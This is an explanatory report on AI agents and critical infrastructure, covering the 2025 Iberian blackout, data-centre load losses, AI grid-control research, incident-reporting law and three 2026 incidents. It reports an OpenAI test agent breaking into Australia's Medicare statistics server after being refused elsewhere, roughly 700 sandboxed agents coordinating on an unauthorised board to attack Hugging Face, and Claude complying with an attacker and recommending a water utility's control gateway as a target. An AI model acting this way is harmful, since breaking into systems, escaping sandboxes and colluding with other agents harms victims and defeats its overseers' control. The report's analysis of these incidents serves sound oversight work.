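Rollback means returning a system to an earlier working state. Backups need to be stored where the agent has no access, unlike the recent ones at PocketOS. Staff also need to practise restoring them, since a backup may turn out to be incomplete or months old. This practice takes staff time, and copying data can slow routine work. A restoration that takes 13 hours may be acceptable for a cost report but not for a hospital's medication records.

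An undo period helps only if someone notices the mistake before it ends. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, Railway's 48-hour period ends at six on Sunday evening, before most office staff return. A longer period would cover the weekend, but the company would pay for the extra storage and wait longer to remove data it meant to delete.

Restoring a database also does not bring back money that has left the company's bank account. For the procurement agent, the nearest equivalent would be to hold large payments for a day and send the finance staff a list of them through a channel the agent cannot alter, though suppliers would then get their money a day later.

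## The 2025 Iberian blackout and automatic controllers that act together

PocketOS needed days to recover from a nine-second deletion, but the damage was limited to one company and its customers. On 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

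ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, lists power plants, protective devices, manual switches and weak rules among the causes of the blackout, but no AI system. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in the panel's earlier findings pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. The case matters for AI agents because investigators could measure how numerous devices, each following its own settings, together brought down a whole system.

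### How voltage got out of control

Grid operators have to keep frequency and voltage within limits. Frequency, normally 50 cycles a second in Europe, shows whether generation matches demand across the connected system. Voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Too much reactive power in an area raises the voltage there. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, and it can be absorbed by power plants or by shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when voltage is high.

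Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output:

Q = kP

Here P is the power a plant generates, Q is the reactive power it absorbs, and k is a constant. If k is 0.2, a plant generating 500 MW absorbs 100 Mvar of reactive power. If its output drops to 300 MW, it absorbs only 60 Mvar, and the other 40 Mvar stay on the grid and push the voltage up. A plant with dynamic voltage control would absorb more whenever the voltage rose, whatever its output.

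In the half hour before the collapse, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators in Spain and France stopped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These measures left the lines carrying less power, so voltages rose, but they were still within the normal range at 12:32. The table shows the sequence from then on.

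| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW; smaller wind and solar units lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
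| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The grid lost more than 2,500 MW of generation in the 78 seconds to 12:33:18. Demand on local networks also rose by about 317 MW, partly because high voltage had switched off rooftop solar panels.

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and brought other plants closer to their own limits. A simple model shows why such a process can either fade or run away. Suppose an initial loss L causes a further loss of gL, which causes another of g²L, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

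L + gL + g²L + … = L / (1 − g)

An initial loss of 355 MW grows to 710 MW if g is 0.5 and to 3,550 MW if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left to disconnect. The three large losses in Spain grew from 355 to 727 to 928 MW. These figures do not measure g, although they resemble a runaway process, because other changes were also raising the voltage. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* also reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of these disconnections.

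### Settings that protected each plant

A protective device disconnects a plant before high voltage damages it. That is reasonable for one plant, but grid rules have to leave enough margin between normal voltages and the voltages at which plants disconnect. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, but required its generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. An operator could therefore run the network at a permitted voltage at which some plants could already disconnect.

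Some plants disconnected from the grid too early because their owners had set the protection devices to trip below the required voltage, or without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a passage of the panel's report according to which Spanish voltage was above 1.1 times its nominal value for only 16 seconds.

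Conventional power stations did not control the voltage well either. Several large ones delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, and their owners paid no penalty. According to Power Magazine, the settings in several cases seemed to follow the manufacturer's defaults. Default settings can cause a common-mode failure, because unconnected owners can end up with the same unsuitable setting.

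Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes before the collapse, when the oscillations pushed voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators could not connect the rest in time. The panel recommends switching reactors automatically and having renewable plants respond to voltage. Both changes would give automatic devices more control, but with rules that counteract a voltage rise.

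The automatic defences worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. When frequency drops, they disconnect groups of customers so that demand matches generation again. But high voltage had started this collapse, and disconnecting customers also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, which can raise voltage further. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the blackout. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

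An AI agent controlling a power plant could cause the same problem by protecting its own plant at the wrong moment, though the blackout cannot show how often this would happen.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers can also disconnect together. On 10 July 2024, part of a 230 kV power line failed in an area with many data centres, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, reconstructs the event in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). The review does not name the location, but PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, places it in the area served by the Virginia utility Dominion.

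The line had automatic equipment that reconnected it after a fault, since many faults clear by themselves. This fault did not, so three attempts from each end produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, the longest lasting 66 milliseconds. Many data centres had equipment that switched the site to backup power if it detected three dips within a minute, and the site stayed on backup until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW disconnected at that moment and stayed off for hours.

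Each rule makes sense on its own. Reconnecting a line quickly usually restores service, and repeated dips at a data centre are a good reason to expect an outage. Together, the rules turned a routine fault into a loss of demand equal to a large power station's output. Testing the line equipment or a single data centre would not have revealed the problem.

This kind of sudden drop in demand did little damage in 2024, but it has happened again on a larger scale. PJM reports a second loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025, though NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power after a conductor came loose on another line. Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) calls it the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. Dominion's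 preliminary timeline shows a first drop of 2,970 MW. That raised the voltage, and 67 seconds later another 1,099 MW disconnected. The two drops add up to more than the net loss of about 3,800 MW, probably because some demand had returned between them.

The second drop resembles the Spanish cascade because equipment that left the grid raised the voltage for equipment that remained, but this time the cascade stopped. Overvoltage devices and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which produce reactive power, and PJM brought the imbalance between generation and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

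These data centres may well have been running AI models, but no model decided to disconnect them. Their power supplies followed fixed rules.

### 600,000 batteries and one price

Small devices can have the same effect if there are enough of them. Suppose 600,000 homes have batteries that can each charge at 5 kW, and all of them start when the price of electricity falls below a certain level. Demand jumps by

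600,000 × 5 kW = 3,000,000 kW = 3,000 MW

That is more than the generation Spain lost in those 78 seconds. If the batteries had been supplying power at 5 kW each before the price fell, the swing would be 6,000 MW. Under Europe's incident classification, losing more than 3,000 MW of generation within 15 minutes is serious enough for an expert investigation.

The total is much steadier if the batteries act independently. Suppose each one is charging half the time, at moments unrelated to the others. Average demand is 1,500 MW, and its standard deviation is

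2.5 kW × √600,000 ≈ 1,900 kW = 1.9 MW

because a load that is either 0 or 5 kW with equal probability has a standard deviation of 2.5 kW. If any two batteries instead have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of N batteries becomes

2.5 kW × √(N[1 + (N − 1)ρ])

With ρ = 0.01, it is about 150 MW, nearly 80 times as large. A researcher comparing two homes would hardly notice a 1% correlation, but it largely determines how the whole group behaves.

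Now suppose a language-model agent runs each battery. The agents' randomness would spread their decisions out a little, but they would still read the same price and, if they ran on the same model, would tend to interpret it the same way. The problem here would come from copies of a model behaving alike, whereas in agent bullwhip it comes from copies behaving differently. A supplier that controlled all the batteries could also cause the jump with one faulty update.

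A random delay of up to 15 minutes before each battery responds would help by slowing the rise in demand to about 200 MW a minute. A guardrail could impose the delay, and a household would lose at most 15 minutes of cheap power. The Iberian panel similarly recommends smoothing rapid changes in power plants' output.

### What the grid's protections assume

The best-known protection is the N-1 principle, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. It comes first in the operational security rules of *Policy 3*, an older ENTSO-E operating handbook. Operators simulate each loss in turn and change the flow of power until the grid would survive any one of them.

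The principle relies heavily on failures being independent. Two lines that share an unsuitable setting can fail together far more often than two unrelated lines, and the same is true of checkers that are copies of one model. Planners study some linked failures, such as the loss of two lines on the same towers, but a default setting shared by hundreds of plants is harder to add to the list of failures they study.

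Reserves are generators and batteries that hold back some capacity for use within seconds or minutes. Operators plan them around one large loss, so they also assume that several will not happen at once for the same reason. According to NERC's review, planners had historically prepared for sudden losses of generation but not for losses of demand as large as the one in 2024. Generation reserves were also of little use at the start of the Spanish collapse. Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW that day, but it lacked ways to absorb reactive power.

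Trained operators, who in North America must pass a certification exam, can respond to both linked and separate failures, but they need time. PJM's staff had minutes in July 2026. In Spain, the grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe 22 seconds after the Granada disconnection.

Mandatory standards depend on compliance, though not on failures being independent. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, writes that its daily calculations always assumed that generators would meet their obligations. The company has an interest in drawing attention to the generators, but the panel also found that some plants did not comply. A standard can also link failures. Spain's rules on reactive power led renewable plants across the country to respond to a fall in output in the same unhelpful way.

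Data centres do not yet fall under NERC's reliability standards. In May 2026, NERC issued a voluntary guideline warning that such losses leave operators almost no time to respond, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026). NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026) describe an alert, planned for the same month, that lists essential actions for the industry. On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the US energy regulator ordered NERC to submit the first binding standards by the end of the year. These will not specify which voltage dips a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. NERC expects to cover that in 2027.

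The draft rules would register data centre sites of 50 MW or more. A similar threshold would miss the home batteries, which are each 10,000 times smaller. Grid operators in Spain had the same problem with rooftop solar systems, most of which they could neither monitor nor control.

Public investigation is the protection best suited to finding shared causes, and European law required one after the blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), experts from two unaffected grid operators led the 49-member investigation panel. The panel published the facts in October 2025 and the causes in March 2026. It found that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. Its recommendations are voluntary, so they can prevent another failure only if companies act on them in time.

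### AI agents on simulated grids

Researchers have been testing AI grid operators in simulation for years. Many take part in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that began in 2019. The agents use reinforcement learning, not language models, and their goal is to keep the grid running as long as possible. At each step, an agent can change how lines connect inside a substation to reroute power away from lines that are close to overloading.

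*Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) applies a method inspired by AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching through possible moves, to running a power grid. The test grid has 14 substations, 20 lines and five generators. The experiments use 1,004 scenarios of 8,064 steps each, with 10% held out for testing. This split tests whether an agent can handle unfamiliar patterns of supply and demand, but not whether it can run an unfamiliar grid.

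The speed of an agent that controls a power grid matters as much as the quality of its decisions, so *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reports both how long the grid keeps running and how many milliseconds the agent takes per decision, including the time spent screening possible actions.

Language-model agents mostly do slower engineering work. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested an agent that reads requests to connect new customers or power plants to the grid and chooses among 11 simulation tools to study whether each connection is safe. The agent interpreted all 50 requests on a standard test grid correctly but chose the right tool in only 84% of cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. It also passed 49 of 56 separate cases that tested whether it could learn from its failures. That accuracy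 could be useful in a study that an engineer will check over several days, but it is far too low for switching live equipment.

*GridMind* (2025), a different system with nearly the same name, takes another approach. Its language-model agents call conventional solvers for every number. One agent simulates the loss of each transmission element, as an N-1 study does, and ranks the results by severity. Using solvers makes invented figures less likely, but an agent can still choose the wrong problem to solve.

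*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes *GridDebugAgent*, which goes further and changes a simulated grid. The agent looks for faults, adjusts the equipment and reruns the simulation, repeating these steps until no fault remains or it reaches a limit on attempts. In one example, it disconnects a line, finds that voltage is too high at two points, lowers generator settings and confirms that the problem is gone.

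That check depends on the accuracy of the simulation. An agent that tried to lower the voltage in Spain by cutting a renewable plant's output would have raised it, because the plant would also have absorbed less reactive power. A simulation with the wrong control rule for the plant would not show this rise. *GridDebugAgent* also uses power-flow calculations, which find the state in which a grid settles. The Iberian grid never settled, and an agent would have needed to finish its diagnosis, action and check within seconds.

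None of these experiments puts many agents, each with its own owner and objective, on the same grid. Such a test would be the most direct way to study the danger seen in Spain and Virginia. Researchers could run 100 copies of an agent on a simulated grid, give each one a plant to protect, and compare the results with those from 100 agents built on different models.

### What live control rooms allow

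Grid operators give AI much less freedom in control rooms than researchers give it in simulations. California's grid operator, CAISO, is testing Genie, a language-model tool made by the software company OATI, to reduce repetitive checking and reporting. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* explains that the tool will advise staff, who will make the final decisions. EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, has developed an application that lets staff ask questions about alarms and operating data in ordinary language (EPRI, 2026).

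Some operators have larger plans. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that AI-driven automation could improve real-time control of the Texas grid. In Britain, NESO is working with Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, on a "Grand Optimiser" for deciding which power plants should run. The published work on it consists of a system design, a development plan and a mock-up of the screens.

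An advisory tool would not have stopped the Iberian collapse, because nobody would have had time to read its advice. It might have helped earlier that morning, when voltage was becoming less stable, by showing how many reactors were disconnected. But *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* warns that AI could condition people not to understand the grid that the AI depends on.

In 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarised. The new standards NERC is preparing concern data centres as customers, not AI in control rooms. Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, held a session in March 2026 on uses of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce the risks (Texas RE, 2026).

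Some people in the industry have suggested changing NERC's security standards so that an AI agent could qualify for the same access as a vetted employee. A commentary on Energy Central strongly opposes this, arguing that nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure that a fault will not return in another form. It concludes that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the main grid, though staff could still use AI in their own work. Ordinary protection software can also contain hidden faults, as the Spanish settings did, but engineers can read a voltage threshold and correct it.

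## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal and the duty to report

Grid operators can keep AI agents out of their control rooms by not installing any, but Services Australia had no such choice about the agent that broke into its statistics server over the internet in June 2026. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. The agent, which OpenAI was testing, read files that were not public but apparently took no patient records. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the break-in and another four to tell the government. By its own account, it had no obligation to tell anyone.

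### What the agent did

OpenAI was testing the agent, built on an unreleased model, in an internal evaluation that required it to find information online about public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where the public can look up Medicare figures.

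According to OpenAI's email to the agency, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The test file did no damage, but it means the agent could write to the server as well as read from it. Unlike the PocketOS agent, which had misused a valid token, this one had no permission to access the server in this way.

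The portal does not hold individual records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI also said its review "found no evidence of patient records being accessed", as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports, but that would be weak reassurance by itself because neither the company nor the agency noticed the break-in when it happened. The non-public material that the agent saw consisted of things like aggregate statistics and internal file names.

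What happened at other agencies is less clear. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* lists three that the agent may have affected: the health institute, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department. The Guardian later counted three other systems that the agent had accessed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). "Accessed" may include reading public pages, which would fit with the failed attempt at the institute. In November the government published the recommendations of its rapid review of the incident, but not the findings.

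### Eighty-three days

TechRadar puts the delay between the break-in and OpenAI's email at 84 days, counting from 18 June, the American date of the break-in, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the agent broke in early on 19 June, so the delay was 83 days.

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
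| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email to Services Australia's confirmation of the flaw | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |

OpenAI found the incident while looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Some delay is understandable, because a filter that wrongly flagged one run in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms for every billion runs, and someone would have to check each one.

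The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI told ITPro that it spent them "validating and investigating the facts", but Services Australia could have been checking its own server at the same time. Until the agency knew about the flaw, anyone else who found it could have used it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said in November that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is roughly right, four weeks is a long time to leave a government server exposed.

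OpenAI sent its email to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw it about 36 hours later, in a daily sweep, and began validating the flaw after the weekend. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. HeadTopics reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

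An earlier audit had rated the agency's procedures for investigating and responding to cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*, so its slow response was not entirely a surprise. Even if OpenAI had warned the agency sooner, someone would still have had to read the warning and act on it.

OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised to set up an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee and outlined new internal measures against rogue agents, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

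### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, before OpenAI had noticed the Medicare break-in, other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing these agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. Gulf News reports that the agents got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers.

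METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

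Testing one agent at a time could easily miss this danger. If each agent had a 1% chance of attacking an outside company when tested alone, about 12 of 1,200 agents acting independently would attack, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. A total of 700 would be practically impossible unless the agents influenced each other or reacted to something they shared. The real chance for a single agent is unknown, but the messages make mutual influence plausible. Batteries that respond to the same price can surge together without communicating, but these agents could also pass on what they had learned.

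According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers four days later. Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Services Australia did not notice the agent in its Medicare portal, and many hospitals and water utilities might also miss one in their systems. Such organisations can take years to patch software and build defences, Gulf News reports. They would depend heavily on a warning from the developer.

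### A disobedient agent or a badly secured test

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented" and said of the Australian case that its models "took actions we did not intend". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review likewise describes "mis-aligned activity", meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. On this view, the main problem is the model, which tried to get around a refusal that a human researcher would normally have accepted.

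Some experts blame OpenAI instead. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents had done what OpenAI trained them to do and that the sandbox security was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the Hugging Face attack negligence, although he sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council.

The two explanations are compatible, since the harm required both a model that would break in and a test that let it reach a real target. The critics' argument is particularly strong for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack and so had every reason to expect them to try to escape the sandbox.

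That criticism applies less clearly to the Medicare case. The agent needed the internet for its research, so reaching a government website was part of its job. OpenAI could still have placed a guardrail between the agent and the internet, such as a program that let it open pages but restricted what it could send to them. This would also have blocked some legitimate searches, because many public databases require users to fill in a form. An alarm might have interfered less with the research. If a site had refused the agent access and the agent had kept trying, the alarm could have let a person stop the run that day instead of discovering it in August.

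The portal itself had a weakness that let an outsider give the server instructions. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

### Whom the reporting laws bind

Many operators of critical infrastructure already have to report serious cyber incidents within hours or days. The table gives the periods in three laws.

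| Law | Time allowed for the first reports | Who must report |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | 12 hours if the incident significantly affects the availability of the asset; 72 hours for other relevant incidents | The entity responsible for the affected asset |
| The EU's NIS2 directive | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a fuller notification | Organisations in listed sectors, for significant incidents affecting their own services |
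| The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Covered organisations, for incidents that they experience |

The Australian duty is in force. NIS2 applies through national laws, which EU countries had to pass by October 2024, though many were late. The American duty depends on a final rule from CISA, which proposed the rule in 2024 and later moved its target for finalizing it to May 2026.

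None of these duties would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in, even if they had all applied to the portal, because they fall on the organisation whose systems or services the incident affects. An AI developer may also have such a duty, for example because it provides cloud services, but only for incidents affecting its own services, not for a break-in by its agent elsewhere.

The reporting deadlines also run only from when the organisation learns of the incident or, under the American law, reasonably believes that one has occurred. Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI, so it could have met a 72-hour deadline without reporting anything until September. These laws work reasonably well when the victim notices an attack and the attacker would never report it. In this case the developer knew of the break-in first and had no duty to report it.

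OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could currently choose whether to notify the victim, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### What a deadline would have changed

If a 72-hour reporting rule had applied from when OpenAI recorded the incident on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia by 15 August, 57 days after the break-in instead of 83. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days between the break-in and OpenAI's recording of it.

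Such a rule could even discourage a developer from searching its records, since it has nothing to report until it finds something. A duty to monitor agents while they run would deal with the longer part of the delay. The early warning in NIS2 would help with the rest. It lets an organisation report a suspected incident within a day and send the details later, so a developer would not have to finish its investigation before warning the victim.

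The warning also has to reach the right people. If every developer had to send warnings to a single government address staffed around the clock, an email like OpenAI's would not have sat unread for a day and a half.

### Australia's planned rules

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting, but according to Bot Mutiny, the text recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets no rule or start date. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can penalise companies. Albanese also said that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would set out how companies must notify the government. HeadTopics reports that the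 length of the reporting period remains unclear.

The recommendations also cover near misses, which could be useful because a failed attempt to break into a hospital, though harmless, shows that the same model might succeed elsewhere. A rule limited to successful break-ins would leave out the agent's earlier attempt at the health institute.

It is unclear whether OpenAI broke existing law. HeadTopics states that the agent did not, but the federal police said only that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Computer intrusion offences usually depend on what a person knew and intended, and apparently nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in.

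The review therefore asked officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company whose AI model causes harm if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not have to prove that an employee wanted the break-in, but a court would have to decide which steps were reasonable. An obvious candidate would be an alarm that goes off when an agent with open internet access repeatedly tries to get past a refusal.

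### Rewards and penalties for reporting

The US government has also asked AI companies to report incidents, but it has moved from threats towards incentives. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

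On 12 November, the task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and ways for infrastructure operators to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information was due to expire in December.

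No binding rule had followed by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other signatories of a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and announce controls that stop models from entering systems in "unexpected ways". The published milestones include no deadline for telling a victim about an incident.

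Protection from liability encourages reporting only if silence is more expensive. Suppose a company expects a penalty *F* if somebody else discovers what its agent did, and the chance of that is *d*. If the company reports the incident itself, it pays only a share *r* of the penalty. Looking only at penalties, it saves money by reporting when

*rF* < *dF*

or simply when *r* < *d*. In the Medicare case, nobody else had noticed the break-in after 83 days, so *d* may have been low. If it was 5%, even a 90% discount would not have been enough, because reporting would have cost 10% of the penalty and silence an average of 5%.

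A government could add a separate penalty *H* for concealment. Reporting then pays when

*rF* < *d*(*F* + *H*)

With a $10 million penalty, the same 90% discount and a 5% chance of discovery, *H* would have to exceed $10 million. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Bot Mutiny, doubts that fines can ever be large enough for such wealthy companies and wants their leaders to be criminally liable.

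The calculation leaves out reputation, which gives companies another reason to report early, and the possibility that an employee will tell the press. Full immunity would let companies report without penalty, but it would also remove the penalty for running a careless test. A government could instead protect only the report, so that coming forward would not add to a company's penalty but the company could still be liable for the break-in. CNA notes that AI companies disclosed some of this year's incidents only after independent researchers had found them, and each such discovery makes staying silent riskier.

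## The AI-assisted attack on Monterrey's water utility

In January 2026, an unknown attacker used language models to break into the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico. Anthropic's Claude, working as the attacker's agent inside the utility's office network, found a route towards the systems that run the waterworks. The attacker tried to get into those systems but could not guess the password. This attack was deliberate, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems without being told to.

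### The wider campaign

The fullest account is *AI in the Breach* by Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial control systems. Another security company, Gambit Security, had recovered a large collection of the attacker's material in late February and asked Dragos to help with the part about the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The files are good evidence of what the attacker tried, but probably weaker evidence of what the utility's staff noticed.

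The utility was one victim of a campaign against Mexican public bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* lists 11 government organisations as well as the utility. Gambit counted nine agencies, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government…*, and ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) gives at least ten. Dragos dates the break-in at the utility to January 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* describes the attack on it as lasting the whole campaign.

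Gambit reported the theft of about 195 million taxpayer records, but Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

The attacker had Claude plan the intrusion, write the tools and run them, and had OpenAI's GPT models sort the collected data and write it up in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines in 49 modules, and Claude revised it whenever something failed. A second program, for controlling the compromised machines remotely, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos found that the techniques were publicly documented, and estimates that the models reduced days or weeks of programming to hours. The estimate is based on its analysts' experience, since no human team attempted the same job for comparison.

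According to a news report quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, but then complied and executed thousands of commands. SC Media reports that the attackers presented the work as a hunt for software bugs and later as authorised security research.

### How Claude found the control system

The attacker had asked Claude for a broad survey of the office network. One server ran an industrial gateway, which passes data between the plant and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment from a web page. In the Purdue model, such a gateway sits at the border between the levels that run the site and the business levels above them.

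According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, Claude classified the gateway as high-value because of its link to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target, although the attacker had not asked about industrial equipment. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords. Two rounds of automated guessing failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems or seen any of the plant's operations.

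Claude found the gateway unprompted only in a limited sense. An intruder who asks a model to survey a network is implicitly asking it to rank what it finds, so the ranking doesn't suggest that Claude had any aim of its own to attack a water supply. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) also reports that the attacker told Claude to attack the gateway after learning it was there. The attacker made that decision, but without Claude, a data thief with no interest in waterworks might never have noticed the gateway.

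Dragos considers this the main danger, because far more attackers know office networks than industrial ones. Suppose 1,000 intruders get into utilities' office networks in a year, and only 20 of them would recognise an industrial gateway. If a model points out the gateway to all 1,000 and one in ten tries to get through it, the number of attempts rises from at most 20 to 100, even though the attackers are no more skilled.

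### Knowledge that was new only to the attacker

Dragos concluded that current models add no new capability specific to industrial control, but it also wrote that the AI supplied industrial knowledge the attacker lacked. Both can be true, because that knowledge had long been available in manuals. Dragos sells industrial security and so has a reason to exaggerate such threats, which makes its conclusion that the models add no new capability fairly credible.

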